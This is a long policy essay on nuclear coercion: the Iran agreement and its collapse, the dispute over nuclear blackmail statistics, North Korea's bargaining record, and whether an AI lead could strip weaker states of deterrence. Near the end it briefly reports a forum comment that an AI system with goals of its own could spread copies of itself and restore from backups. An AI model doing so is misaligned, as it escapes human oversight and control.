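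Events after 2018 are better evidence that pressure was not enough. The Trump administration restored the sanctions, and by 2020 Iran was exporting less than half a million barrels of oil a day, compared with just over a million at the low point before the 2015 deal. The sanctions were hurting Iran more than before, yet it expanded its nuclear program. Pauly treats this almost as a natural experiment, but other things had changed besides the level of assurance. The United States had just abandoned an agreement, and it was now making twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment. Haun's theory, which predicts that targets resist larger demands, could therefore also explain Iran's response.

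Sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to negotiate, but it would probably have refused any deal that banned enrichment entirely or left the main sanctions in place.

### Compliance and withdrawal

Iran largely kept the agreement. The IAEA reported that Iran stayed within the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. Iran's economy grew by 13.4 percent that year, mostly because it could sell oil again.

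The relief was still smaller than Iran had hoped. Foreign banks had paid billions of dollars in fines for breaking earlier sanctions and were afraid to return. For years American officials had also encouraged the belief that the Revolutionary Guards, a part of Iran's armed forces still under sanctions, were involved in every Iranian business. Richard Nephew, who had helped run the sanctions, later doubted that encouraging this belief had been worthwhile, because companies still held it after Washington wanted them to trade with Iran.

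President Trump called the agreement the worst deal ever. He at first certified that Iran was complying, then withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran stayed within the agreement's limits for another year while the Europeans looked for a way to keep trade going, but began exceeding the limits in July 2019. It enriched uranium to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. Ordinary power reactors do not need uranium enriched to 60 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent.

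### Why one president could not bind the next

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Republicans held the majority in 2015 and nearly all of them opposed the deal, so Obama made it an executive agreement. Congress would not repeal its sanctions laws, so Obama could only suspend the sanctions by signing waivers. A president had to renew these regularly, and a successor could restore the sanctions by not signing.

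Iran's negotiators knew that a later president could abandon the agreement, and they asked the Americans what would happen if a Republican won. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could end the agreement "with the stroke of a pen." The administration answered that presidents usually keep their predecessors' agreements and that the rest of the world would blame any president who did not. Kahl told Pauly that Iran expected the other parties to restrain the United States.

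The European governments stayed in the agreement but could not keep their companies in Iran, because the companies needed the American market more. A European payment channel meant to get around the sanctions completed only one transaction. The United States could restore most of the economic pressure alone because the sanctions had never depended on its allies' consent.

The weakness of Washington's promise of sanctions relief did damage even while Washington kept it. A company that invested $100 million in Iran and earned $25 million a year would have needed four years to recover its money, but sanctions came back 28 months after the limits took effect. Careful investors would have stayed away or asked for a higher return, so Iran would have received less than the agreement seemed to offer.

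A treaty would have helped only somewhat, since presidents can leave treaties too. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002 without asking the Senate. But 67 Senate votes would have shown that many Republicans supported the deal, and a Republican president would have had less reason to leave it. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of Pauly's book, suggests that elections and divided power may make it harder for democracies to give convincing assurances.

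President Biden tried to revive the agreement in 2021. The two sides settled most of the technical questions, but Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under a later president. An American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make," and the talks failed.

### Two wars and the missing uranium

In April 2025 Trump, back in office, opened new talks with Iran. Israel attacked on June 13, two days before the next round, and the United States joined on June 22, dropping its heaviest bombs on Fordow and Natanz. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the attacks knocked out nearly every centrifuge at Iran's three known enrichment sites.

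That August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, weeks before their right to do so expired. They had offered to wait if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and returned to talks with the United States. UN sanctions came back at the end of September, although Russia and China refused to recognize them. The Trump administration had tried to use snapback in 2020, but almost every other member of the Security Council said the United States had lost the right by leaving the deal.

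Negotiations resumed in 2026. American and Iranian officials met in Geneva on February 17 and 26, with the head of the IAEA advising them on inspections, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked again, in the war that killed Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its hold on the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil.

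Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) dates the ceasefire to April 8 and a memorandum on ending the war to June 18. The memorandum gave the two sides until August 17 to reach a final agreement, but they missed the deadline. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Iran had also relied on waivers under the 2015 agreement.

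The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium when Israel attacked in June 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stockpile would make about ten. It is unclear how much survived the bombing. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not said what happened to the stockpile and has not let inspectors into the bombed sites. In the quarter before the IAEA's November meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant.

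The inspectors do not know where all of Iran's enrichment sites are either. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency admits that it still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium. Another possible site is Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that the June 2025 strikes did not visibly hit. Iran has said it will assemble centrifuges there, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* found that the tunnels were nearly finished five months after the strikes.

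The 2026 war seems to have changed little in this respect. Attackers hit nuclear facilities again, but according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, the IAEA's assessment in June was much the same as before the war. The agency could hardly have learned much without inspections.

Iran says it will keep its uranium in the country, though it has suggested diluting it under IAEA supervision. Reuters' *Araqchi Says Iran Wants Diplomacy to End War, Trump Says Terms Unacceptable* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi wants guarantees that Washington is serious before going further, while Trump calls Iran's terms unacceptable. In early December Araghchi said Iran was ready for either talks or another war.

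### Was the agreement worth keeping?

Critics were right that the deal was temporary. Obama himself said in April 2015 that after about 13 years Iran would have centrifuges good enough to cut its breakout time almost to zero. By then the countries that had joined the sanctions might not have wanted to reimpose them. The deal also did nothing about Iran's support for armed groups, and sanctions relief gave Iran more money to spend on them.

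Critics also objected that the agreement let Iran avoid admitting its past weapons work. American officials chose not to press for an admission because they thought they already knew what Iran had done, and the stolen files show they were mostly right. The files also show more foreign help and more bomb designs than the IAEA had reported, along with an unfinished tunnel complex for making bomb cores.

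It is much harder to show that leaving was the right response. A broader deal would have been better for the United States, but the Trump administration imposed harsher sanctions than Obama's, demanded such a deal for more than two years, and did not get it. The limits on enrichment and uranium would have lasted until 2031, and the United States could have spent those years trying to extend them. Instead, Iran reached 60 percent enrichment almost ten years before the agreement would have let it go above 3.67 percent.

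Supporters of the withdrawal can point out that Iran chose to enrich to that level, and that the agreement would have left Natanz and Fordow standing. The bombing also damaged Iran's centrifuges more than any negotiation had. But Iran can replace centrifuges, and the strikes ended the inspections that would show whether it was doing so. While it was working, the agreement allowed Iran less than a third of the uranium-235 needed for one bomb, and inspectors could measure the stockpile. Iran may now have enough for ten bombs, and if even 500 basic centrifuges have survived, they could enrich the first bomb's worth to weapons grade in about three months.

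## Did nuclear weapons let weak states extort, or only protect themselves?

North Korea's record is the only direct evidence of what nuclear weapons do for a weak state that Washington wants to disarm. American officials tended to conflate the fear that nuclear weapons would make a hostile government safe from attack with the fear that it would use them to extract money, territory or policy changes from other countries. A 2002 American strategy document, quoted in Sechser's research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, called such weapons "tools of coercion and intimidation."

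Some worries fall between extortion and self-protection. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) quotes Walter Slocombe, a Clinton defense official, who feared that threats to American cities "could coerce the United States into failing to meet its commitments." If Saddam Hussein had had nuclear weapons, for example, he could have used them to deter the United States from driving him out of Kuwait, which he had seized.

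The claim that nuclear weapons protect weak states has decent support, since no foreign army has ever overthrown a nuclear-armed government. But nuclear weapons have not stopped smaller attacks, such as Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 and Iran's missile attacks on Israel. There are also few cases to judge from, because only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. North Korea's protection is hard to credit to nuclear weapons alone, because its artillery near Seoul had already deterred an American strike in 1994.

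### Competing in risk

A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin both sides. Thomas Schelling argued that a government can instead raise the risk of war starting through accident or loss of control, by putting its forces on alert or beginning a small conventional fight. This is called *brinkmanship*. Both sides share the danger, which grows until one of them gives in. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz 2026) describes a crisis in which only one person's judgment prevented nuclear use, after events that no head of state controlled.

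In the formal version of the theory, a side's resolve is the greatest risk of disaster it will run before it gives in:

maximum risk = (value of winning − value of yielding) ÷ (value of winning − value of disaster)

In a hypothetical example, disaster would leave each side 1,000 units worse off than winning. A superpower values overthrowing a hostile regime at 10 units, so it will accept a risk of disaster of at most 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. The regime values its survival at 500 units, so it will accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Once the risk passes 1 percent, the superpower backs off, however strong it is.

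The regime then demands a payment worth 5 to it, for which it will accept a risk of only 0.5 percent. If the superpower would lose 10 by paying, including the damage to its reputation, it will still accept a risk of 1 percent and can outlast the regime.

| What is at stake | Regime will run | Superpower will run | Who gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regime's survival, worth 500 to it and 10 to the superpower | 50% | 1% | Superpower |
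| A payment worth 5 to the regime and 10 to the superpower | 0.5% | 1% | Regime |
| A payment worth 20 to the regime and 2 to the superpower | 2% | 0.2% | Superpower |

The last row is an exception. A shipment of fuel or food can matter a great deal to a poor government and very little to a rich one. Brinkmanship theory therefore predicts that a weak state can extort things the stronger side hardly minds giving up, but will fail when it asks for much more. Because neither side knows exactly how much the other cares, a weak state may still ask for too much.

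Military strength plays almost no part in this model. In a later paper, Powell points out that theorists mostly left it out by assumption. He adds a choice about how much force to use, with more force bringing more risk of escalation. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the side that cares more about the issue. On this reasoning, North Korea's nuclear weapons would keep American actions against it small but would not prevent them altogether. Powell's model also covers the *stability-instability paradox*, the idea that small attacks become safer to start when both sides expect them to stay small.

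### The dispute over the statistics

In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two articles that reached opposite conclusions about nuclear weapons and bargaining. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) used Sechser's list of military threats from 1918 to 2001 to compare countries with and without nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed countries were no better at getting what they demanded. Ten of their 50 threats succeeded.

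Nuclear weapons look even less useful for coercion in Sechser's earlier raw figures. Nuclear states' threats against states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 6 of 33 cases (18 percent), while all other threats succeeded in 81 of 177 (46 percent). This does not show that a nuclear arsenal weakens a threat, because the countries that had one were mostly great powers, which have trouble coercing weak states anyway.

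Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats made for gain are seldom believable. The country making the threat rarely has much at stake, it can usually get what it wants with conventional forces, and using a nuclear weapon would turn the world against it.

The main objection is that most of their cases involved no nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, found one in only 6 of the 50. In the others, such as the American demands on Haiti in the 1990s, the country making the threat just happened to own nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge this, but reply that a test of the belief that nuclear weapons affect every dispute has to include every dispute. Sechser's rules also leave out cases in which a country seizes something first and makes threats afterward, so his data cannot settle whether the danger Slocombe had in mind is real.

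In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) studied only the 20 crises between 1946 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. These crises involved 26 pairs of opponents. After controlling for conventional strength, the stakes, and whether each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, Kroenig found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He reasons that this side expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and will therefore run a greater risk of one.

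In the invented example, if superiority halved the superpower's possible loss to 500, it would accept a 2 percent risk instead of 1 percent. That could decide a close contest over a payment, but it would make no difference against a regime willing to accept a 50 percent risk to survive.

Kroenig's statistics are also fragile. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reran his analysis in *Survivability not Superiority* (2013). Each pair of opponents appears in the data twice, once from each side, so the analysis has to group the two entries together. Faulty labels had combined the 26 pairs into 17 groups, which made the result look more certain than it was.

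| Version of the analysis | Chance of a link at least this strong if superiority had no effect |
|---|---|
| As Kroenig published it | 0.3% |
| With the labels corrected | 3.9% |
| With a better correction for the small sample | 7.2% |

Researchers usually want this figure below 5 percent. A result of 7.2 percent is still some evidence, but classifying a few crises differently would weaken it further. For example, Kroenig counts the 1969 border conflict between the Soviet Union and China as a Soviet victory, although Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. In nearly every case, the side with more nuclear weapons also had stronger conventional forces, so it is very hard to tell which mattered.

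Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and having an arsenal that could survive an attack and hit back. They warn against relying on that result either, because there is so little data. If the link is real, it is encouraging for weak states, which can hide a few missiles much more easily than they can match the American arsenal.

Preble and Ruiz object to this whole approach because they think scholars who favor nuclear superiority treat unique crises as interchangeable data points and leave out concessions by the stronger side. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for instance, President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) is less critical. It argues that nuclear crises do not all work the same way, so researchers get different answers depending on which crises they include.

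Downes and Glaser instead searched for demands that a government had backed with a nuclear threat, either in words or through steps such as a nuclear alert. They found ten since 1945, three of which plausibly succeeded: the American threat of more atomic bombs against Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. They doubt that two of the ten should count as nuclear threats. None of the ten came from a small country confronting a superpower.

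They also explain why the size of an arsenal predicts so little. Governments that care less about a dispute, or have weaker forces, tend to drop out before anyone mentions nuclear weapons. The remaining sides are fairly evenly matched, and what they learn about each other during the crisis decides the outcome. A nuclear threat is more likely to work if it surprises the target, because the target did not allow for it when it chose to fight. Japan in 1945 is the clearest example.

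Both 2013 articles use data that end in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Kroenig's theory still implies that North Korea should be bad at extortion, because the United States will always have far more nuclear weapons. In his Stanton Foundation summary he made the same prediction about a nuclear-armed Iran, though he accepted that Iran would gain something by forcing Washington into a contest of risk-taking.

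Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument is harder to apply to North Korea, whose army could not take what the country wants from the United States or South Korea, and which has little international goodwill left to lose. Downes and Glaser expect a nuclear threat to be more believable when a government has no conventional way to reach its goal. Great powers nearly always had other means, so their poor record with nuclear threats is weak evidence about small states.

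### What North Korea got after 2006

On March 26, 2010, an explosion sank the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, and killed 46 sailors. Investigators from South Korea and several other countries blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denies responsibility. That November, North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island near the disputed sea border, killing two marines and two civilians. South Korea fired back with artillery and considered air strikes, but American officials urged restraint.

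Nuclear weapons may have emboldened North Korea to make these small attacks by protecting it from a larger war (the stability-instability paradox), but its earlier behavior is enough to explain them. It had done similar things, and worse, before it had the bomb. Its commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968, its agents killed 17 South Koreans with a bomb in Burma in 1983, and another bomb destroyed a South Korean airliner in 1987 with 115 people on board. South Korea did not go to war over any of these. In 2010 the North had tested only two nuclear devices, and nobody knew whether it could put one on a missile.

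The attacks also won North Korea nothing it had demanded. The sea border did not move, and in May 2010 South Korea cut off nearly all trade with the North outside a joint industrial park.

| Year | What North Korea wanted | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $10 billion, plus rice and fertilizer, in return for a summit | Presented a list in secret talks | South Korea refused |
| 2015 | An end to propaganda broadcasts at the border | Set a 48-hour deadline and moved troops | South Korea stopped them after the North expressed regret over a landmine blast |
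| 2019 | Relief from the main UN sanctions | Offered to close Yongbyon | The United States refused |
| 2019 | A new American negotiating position by December 31 | Threatened to take a "new path" | The deadline passed without a concession |
| 2020 | An end to leaflets that activists sent north by balloon | Threatened military steps and blew up a liaison office | South Korea banned the leaflets; its Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2023 |

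The 2009 list comes from the memoirs of Lee Myung-bak, South Korea's president at the time. North Korea had done much better without a bomb. Before the first inter-Korean summit, in 2000, the South Korean government and the Hyundai group secretly sent the North about $500 million. South Korea also shipped several hundred thousand tons of rice in most years from 2002 to 2007, and Lee's government stopped the shipments in 2008. The main exception is American energy aid after the 2006 test, and North Korea had to shut down its reactor to get it.

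The evidence from sanctions is much the same. As North Korea tested bigger bombs and longer-range missiles in 2016 and 2017, the UN Security Council banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. In 2018, the first full year after North Korea showed that it could hit American cities, its official exports fell by about 86 percent.

Kim Jong Un gained something from his summits with President Trump in 2018 and 2019. No sitting American president had met a North Korean leader before, and after the first summit Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea, though the sanctions stayed in place. Kim probably would not have got the meeting without his missiles. But he had also paused his nuclear and long-range missile tests and released three American prisoners, so this was closer to a trade than to extortion.

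The sanctions have weakened since then, mostly for other reasons. North Korea supplied its partner Russia with shells and soldiers for the war in Ukraine, and in return Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions violations in 2024.

The two successes in the table involved loudspeakers and leaflets, which South Korea could give up easily. The government was already half willing to stop the leaflets, since it had agreed in 2018 to end such activities. The pattern fits brinkmanship theory fairly well, although North Korea's artillery might have achieved as much without any nuclear weapons. North Korea demanded nothing when it made its most alarming nuclear threats, in 2013, 2016 and 2017, and Downes and Glaser classify all three as attempts to deter the United States.

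A count of demands could miss concessions that governments make before anyone asks. Some scholars argue that acquiring nuclear weapons is enough to produce them. Downes and Glaser reply that in three of the four examples the concessions came from allies, and that the fourth, American recognition of Communist China, has several other explanations. North Korea may yet become a better example. If the United States accepts North Korea's existing arsenal in return for limits on testing, as American officials reportedly considered in 2026, that will be a much larger concession than any the North has won so far.

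### Does paying one threatener encourage others?

Many officials would refuse even a small concession because it might teach others that extortion works. The political scientist Barry Posen, whom Sechser cites, has similarly argued that giving in to a demand invites further predation, while heeding a warning not to attack does not.

How much this matters depends on the danger of refusing. Suppose a demand is for 5 units, and refusing it carries a 0.6 percent risk of a disaster with a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss from refusing is 6, so paying looks slightly better. But refusing would be better if paying raised the chance of another such demand by more than 20 percentage points. If the risk were 2 percent, the expected loss from refusing would be 20, and refusing would be better only if paying led to more than three extra demands. A rule of never paying is therefore a bet that payment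 encourages many new threats, or that potential threateners will hear of the rule and believe it.

Researchers disagree about whether governments learn from one another's concessions in this way. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied crises from the 1930s to the 1960s and found that leaders judged an opponent by its current strength and interests and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015), however, found in statistical data that countries that had backed down faced more challenges afterward.

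There are many more cases of kidnapping to study. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler (2016) estimated that successful negotiations by terrorist kidnappers encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. This is the best evidence for never paying, but it applies poorly to nuclear weapons. Almost any armed group can take a hostage, but a nuclear program takes years and a great deal of money, so few governments can start one in the hope of a ransom.

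There is little sign that the 1994 deal with North Korea tempted other governments to try extortion. Libya revived its nuclear program the next year, and Syria later began building a reactor with North Korean help, but both kept the work secret. A government that wants to be paid for stopping has to let others see what it is doing. Iran did bargain over its enrichment program, but it had begun that program in the 1980s, before the deal. Governments seldom use military threats to get money. Only 15 of Sechser's 210 cases included a demand for reparations.

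Payment may have encouraged North Korea itself, which was paid twice for shutting down the same reactor. But refusing to pay did not discourage it. After the 2012 food-aid deal collapsed, the United States offered no new aid, and North Korea tested four more nuclear devices by the end of 2017. If it had wanted the weapons mainly to trade for aid, several years without an offer should have slowed it down, whereas a government that wants them for its own safety will keep building them whether or not anyone pays.

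Nearly all of this evidence concerns one country, so it is a weak basis for a general rule. It does suggest looking at which capabilities a payment removes. North Korea kept its reactor and could offer to shut it down again, whereas Libya let the United States fly its centrifuge equipment to Tennessee and had nothing left to offer for another payment.

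## Would superiority in AI remove the weaker side's leverage?

North Korea could bargain with the United States because it could do serious harm that the Americans could not prevent. A large enough lead in AI might take that ability away from weaker actors. The dominant power would then have little need to threaten, pay or reassure them, and America's struggles with the four countries would be a poor guide to how that power would behave.

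Several specialists on nuclear weapons doubt that AI will remove the weaker side's leverage, but they have thought mainly about China and Russia. A country with a few dozen warheads is easier to disarm than either, and a country trying to build its first is easier still.

### Fearon's case that nuclear leverage would last

James Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that even an AI far more capable than people would probably not cancel the effects of nuclear weapons. To escape an enemy's nuclear threat, a country must be able to destroy all the enemy's weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterward.

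Fearon begins with limits that apply to any intelligence. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, no computer can know the route before the order goes out. A computer also cannot reliably forecast events that depend on countless hidden interactions, such as whether a war will turn nuclear, because it cannot get the information. Fearon thinks debate is pointless without some such limits, since one can always imagine an AI that defeats the latest countermeasure.

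A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at nearly the same moment. The defender can build decoys, move its launchers at random, and cut its command networks off from outside computers. Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard for any computer. The attacker also cannot rehearse, so thousands of steps have to work the first time, without the daily use that improves an air traffic system.

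Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose a country has hidden 60 warheads, about as many as North Korea has, or 600, about as many as China has.

| Chance of destroying each weapon before launch | Chance of stopping each one that survives | Chance that none of 60 gets through | Chance that none of 600 gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 5% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 0% | 55% | 0.2% |
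| 99% | 90% | 94% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99.4% | 94% |

If the attacker will accept at most a 1 percent risk of losing a city, only the last row meets that limit, and only against the smaller arsenal. Even that figure assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently, but one mistake about which tunnels are in use could spare many weapons at once. The attacker's leaders would also have to trust the estimates. If they thought there was a 5 percent chance that the AI's entire assessment of the arsenal was wrong and the strike would fail, the risk in the best case would rise from 0.6 percent to about 5.6 percent.

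Fearon considers a perfect defense even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the interceptors. If missile defense became nearly perfect, nuclear states would deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling them into enemy cities or hiding them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack air bases.

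North Korea is Fearon's main illustration. Before the nuclear age, a country so small and poor would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but that has not made an invasion safe or persuaded the Kim family to stop building bombs. Fearon infers that the economic growth AI might bring would not help much either. Conventional war resembles a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, while a nuclear crisis resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar argument in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointing out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength and still have little power to coerce it.

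The North Korean example supports Fearon's argument less than he wants, because the country's artillery was already a deterrent before it had a bomb. The American lead has also consisted mostly of more and better weapons of familiar kinds, and nobody has yet tried to coerce North Korea with weapons that could find every launcher.

Fearon's argument also applies only to countries that already have well-hidden nuclear weapons. He expects AI to improve targeting and cyberattacks against other countries. Iraq, Libya and Iran never built a bomb, and a state in their position would have less leverage against a dominant AI power than they had against the United States. If AI made attacks on suspected weapons sites easier and more reliable, the dominant power would have reason to attack on weaker evidence.

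### The case that AI could overturn deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple a rival's power grid or defeat its army but would still fear its nuclear weapons. The United States has roughly this advantage over North Korea now. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear those weapons. AI might expose submarines at sea, pinpoint every mobile launcher, or produce a missile shield that works. If only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, it might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs.

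Hendrycks and his coauthors present these as possibilities and don't estimate how likely each one is. They also note that the United States spent heavily on a missile shield during the Cold War and failed to build one that worked. They want to discourage any government from seeking a monopoly, because they expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the engineering argument that Hendrycks and his coauthors leave out. Pimpale thinks disarming strikes have been out of reach mainly because they cost too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military equipment expensive. If the interceptor's price fell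 to $100,000 while the enemy's missile still cost $1 million, defense would become the better investment.

Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s the leading country might be able to afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of submarines, and laser satellites would look for the submarines themselves, down to about 200 meters. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate warheads could also be much smaller, which might cut the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

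Pimpale predicts that costs will fall by a factor of ten, but the interceptor in the price example becomes a hundred times cheaper. After a tenfold cut, it would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and a few cheap decoys would put the defender at a disadvantage again.

Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. In the accounts Pimpale uses, two rocket companies spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, rockets would become only two to three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, where Pimpale has some evidence that prices can fall. A star tracker, the instrument a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

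Winter-Levy and his coauthor Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, stress that the defender can respond cheaply. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers to create false targets. On land, an army can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. None of this requires advanced AI. An essay on superintelligence and deterrence from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, adds that AI will help the side that hides as well as the side that searches, for example by feeding false images into the searcher's satellites.

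Pimpale argues that a side with much cheaper engineering can keep outspending a defender who uses these tricks. That is plausible if the defender has a small budget, but it doesn't solve the problem of testing. Even if a better satellite finds more launchers in peacetime, its owner can't count the ones it has missed.

### North Korea would lose its protection before China

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a 2026 forum essay, ranks the nuclear states by how well they could hold out against an American lead in AI. China would probably keep its deterrent because it could use its own AI industry to improve its forces. Russia has a large arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its weapons would give it time that it could not use well. The smaller nuclear powers would be much easier to disarm.

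The costs of missile defense support the same conclusion. According to the essay, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to be sure of stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because most would be on the wrong side of the Earth when it launched. Winter-Levy put the price of a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. At a tenth of that price, the system would cost $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford, but it would still fail against an arsenal the size of Russia's.

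North Korea would respond, perhaps by building more missiles. In 2022 it announced that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. This threat discourages a strike on its leaders but makes an accidental war more likely. A missile shield over the United States would also not protect Seoul, which North Korea can reach with short-range weapons.

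A dominant power might not need a strike. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a slower method, in which the stronger state uses its wealth, propaganda and deniable sabotage to win a series of small concessions, none of them worth a nuclear war. China has had this kind of leverage over North Korea for decades, because North Korea depends on it for coal and food, but it has not got North Korea to disarm. The essay also concedes that nobody can predict which small demand a ruler will decide to fight over.

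How much damage counts as unacceptable also depends on the stronger side. American policy has long treated the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty. A government that took this distinction seriously might attack without being sure of complete success, although many academics think that even one surviving submarine makes a first strike pointless. An AI system with goals of its own might care even less about such losses. A comment on the forum essay points out that such a system could spread copies of itself widely and restore what it lost from backups. Weaker actors would then keep their weapons but lose most of their leverage, because they could no longer threaten anything the other side valued.

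### The years before the leverage is gone

A weaker state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act before that happens. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that some governments might risk nuclear war to prevent *trampling*, its term for the use of an AI advantage to destroy a country's independence.

Under Powell's condition for preventive war, a declining state may attack if the coming shift in power is large enough relative to what fighting would destroy. If a nuclear war would destroy half of everything at stake, no shift in power could justify it. But if sabotaging the rival's data centers would destroy only a tenth, a rise of 12 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning would be enough to justify the sabotage. A declining nuclear state is therefore more likely to choose sabotage, accepting some risk of escalation, than to start a nuclear war.

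Such a state may also misjudge how much time it has. American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 because their filters picked up radioactive dust. A breakthrough in AI leaves no such physical trace. Winter-Levy notes that if the breakthrough mainly helps a country analyze satellite images it already collects, its rivals may never learn that their launchers have become visible. They may also panic over a breakthrough that has not happened. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if no country could carry out such a strike.

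The speed of AI progress matters for the same reason. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest American missile submarine, whose construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI packed decades of military research into a few years, no government could replace its submarines in time, though it could still put up netting and decoys. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could change their conclusion, but add that armies take years to absorb new technology, which would slow the attacker too.

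### A more complete dominance than in 2000

Other countries limited what the United States could do even when it was strongest. Iraq's trading partners helped it escape sanctions, and Russia and China could veto UN resolutions. Fear for Seoul was the main reason the United States did not strike North Korea in 1994.

Some writers on AI risk expect a dominant AI power to be free of most of these limits. They imagine that the winner of an AI race, or a coalition that formed peacefully, would hold a near-monopoly on armed force worldwide, while AI systems watched every country for forbidden weapons. Critics object that the United States already policed the world in 2000. These writers reply that it could not have made even China stop a dangerous program, because China had nuclear weapons and Russia might have felt threatened enough to use its own. American dominance also faded within a generation,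 whereas they think a monopoly enforced by AI could last for centuries.

A power that could watch every laboratory would be different in kind from the United States, which could not find out what was in Iraq's weapons plants without Iraqi cooperation. Such a power would have much less need to coerce anyone into opening a laboratory. It is harder to know whether such a monopoly will ever exist. Those who expect it point to the long-run consolidation of states. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 states in 1648, and the same territory now has about seven. But the number of independent states in the world has grown greatly since 1945, and the system of rival states has lasted for centuries. Skeptics suspect that a single center of power seems inevitable partly because it is easier to imagine than a balance among many.

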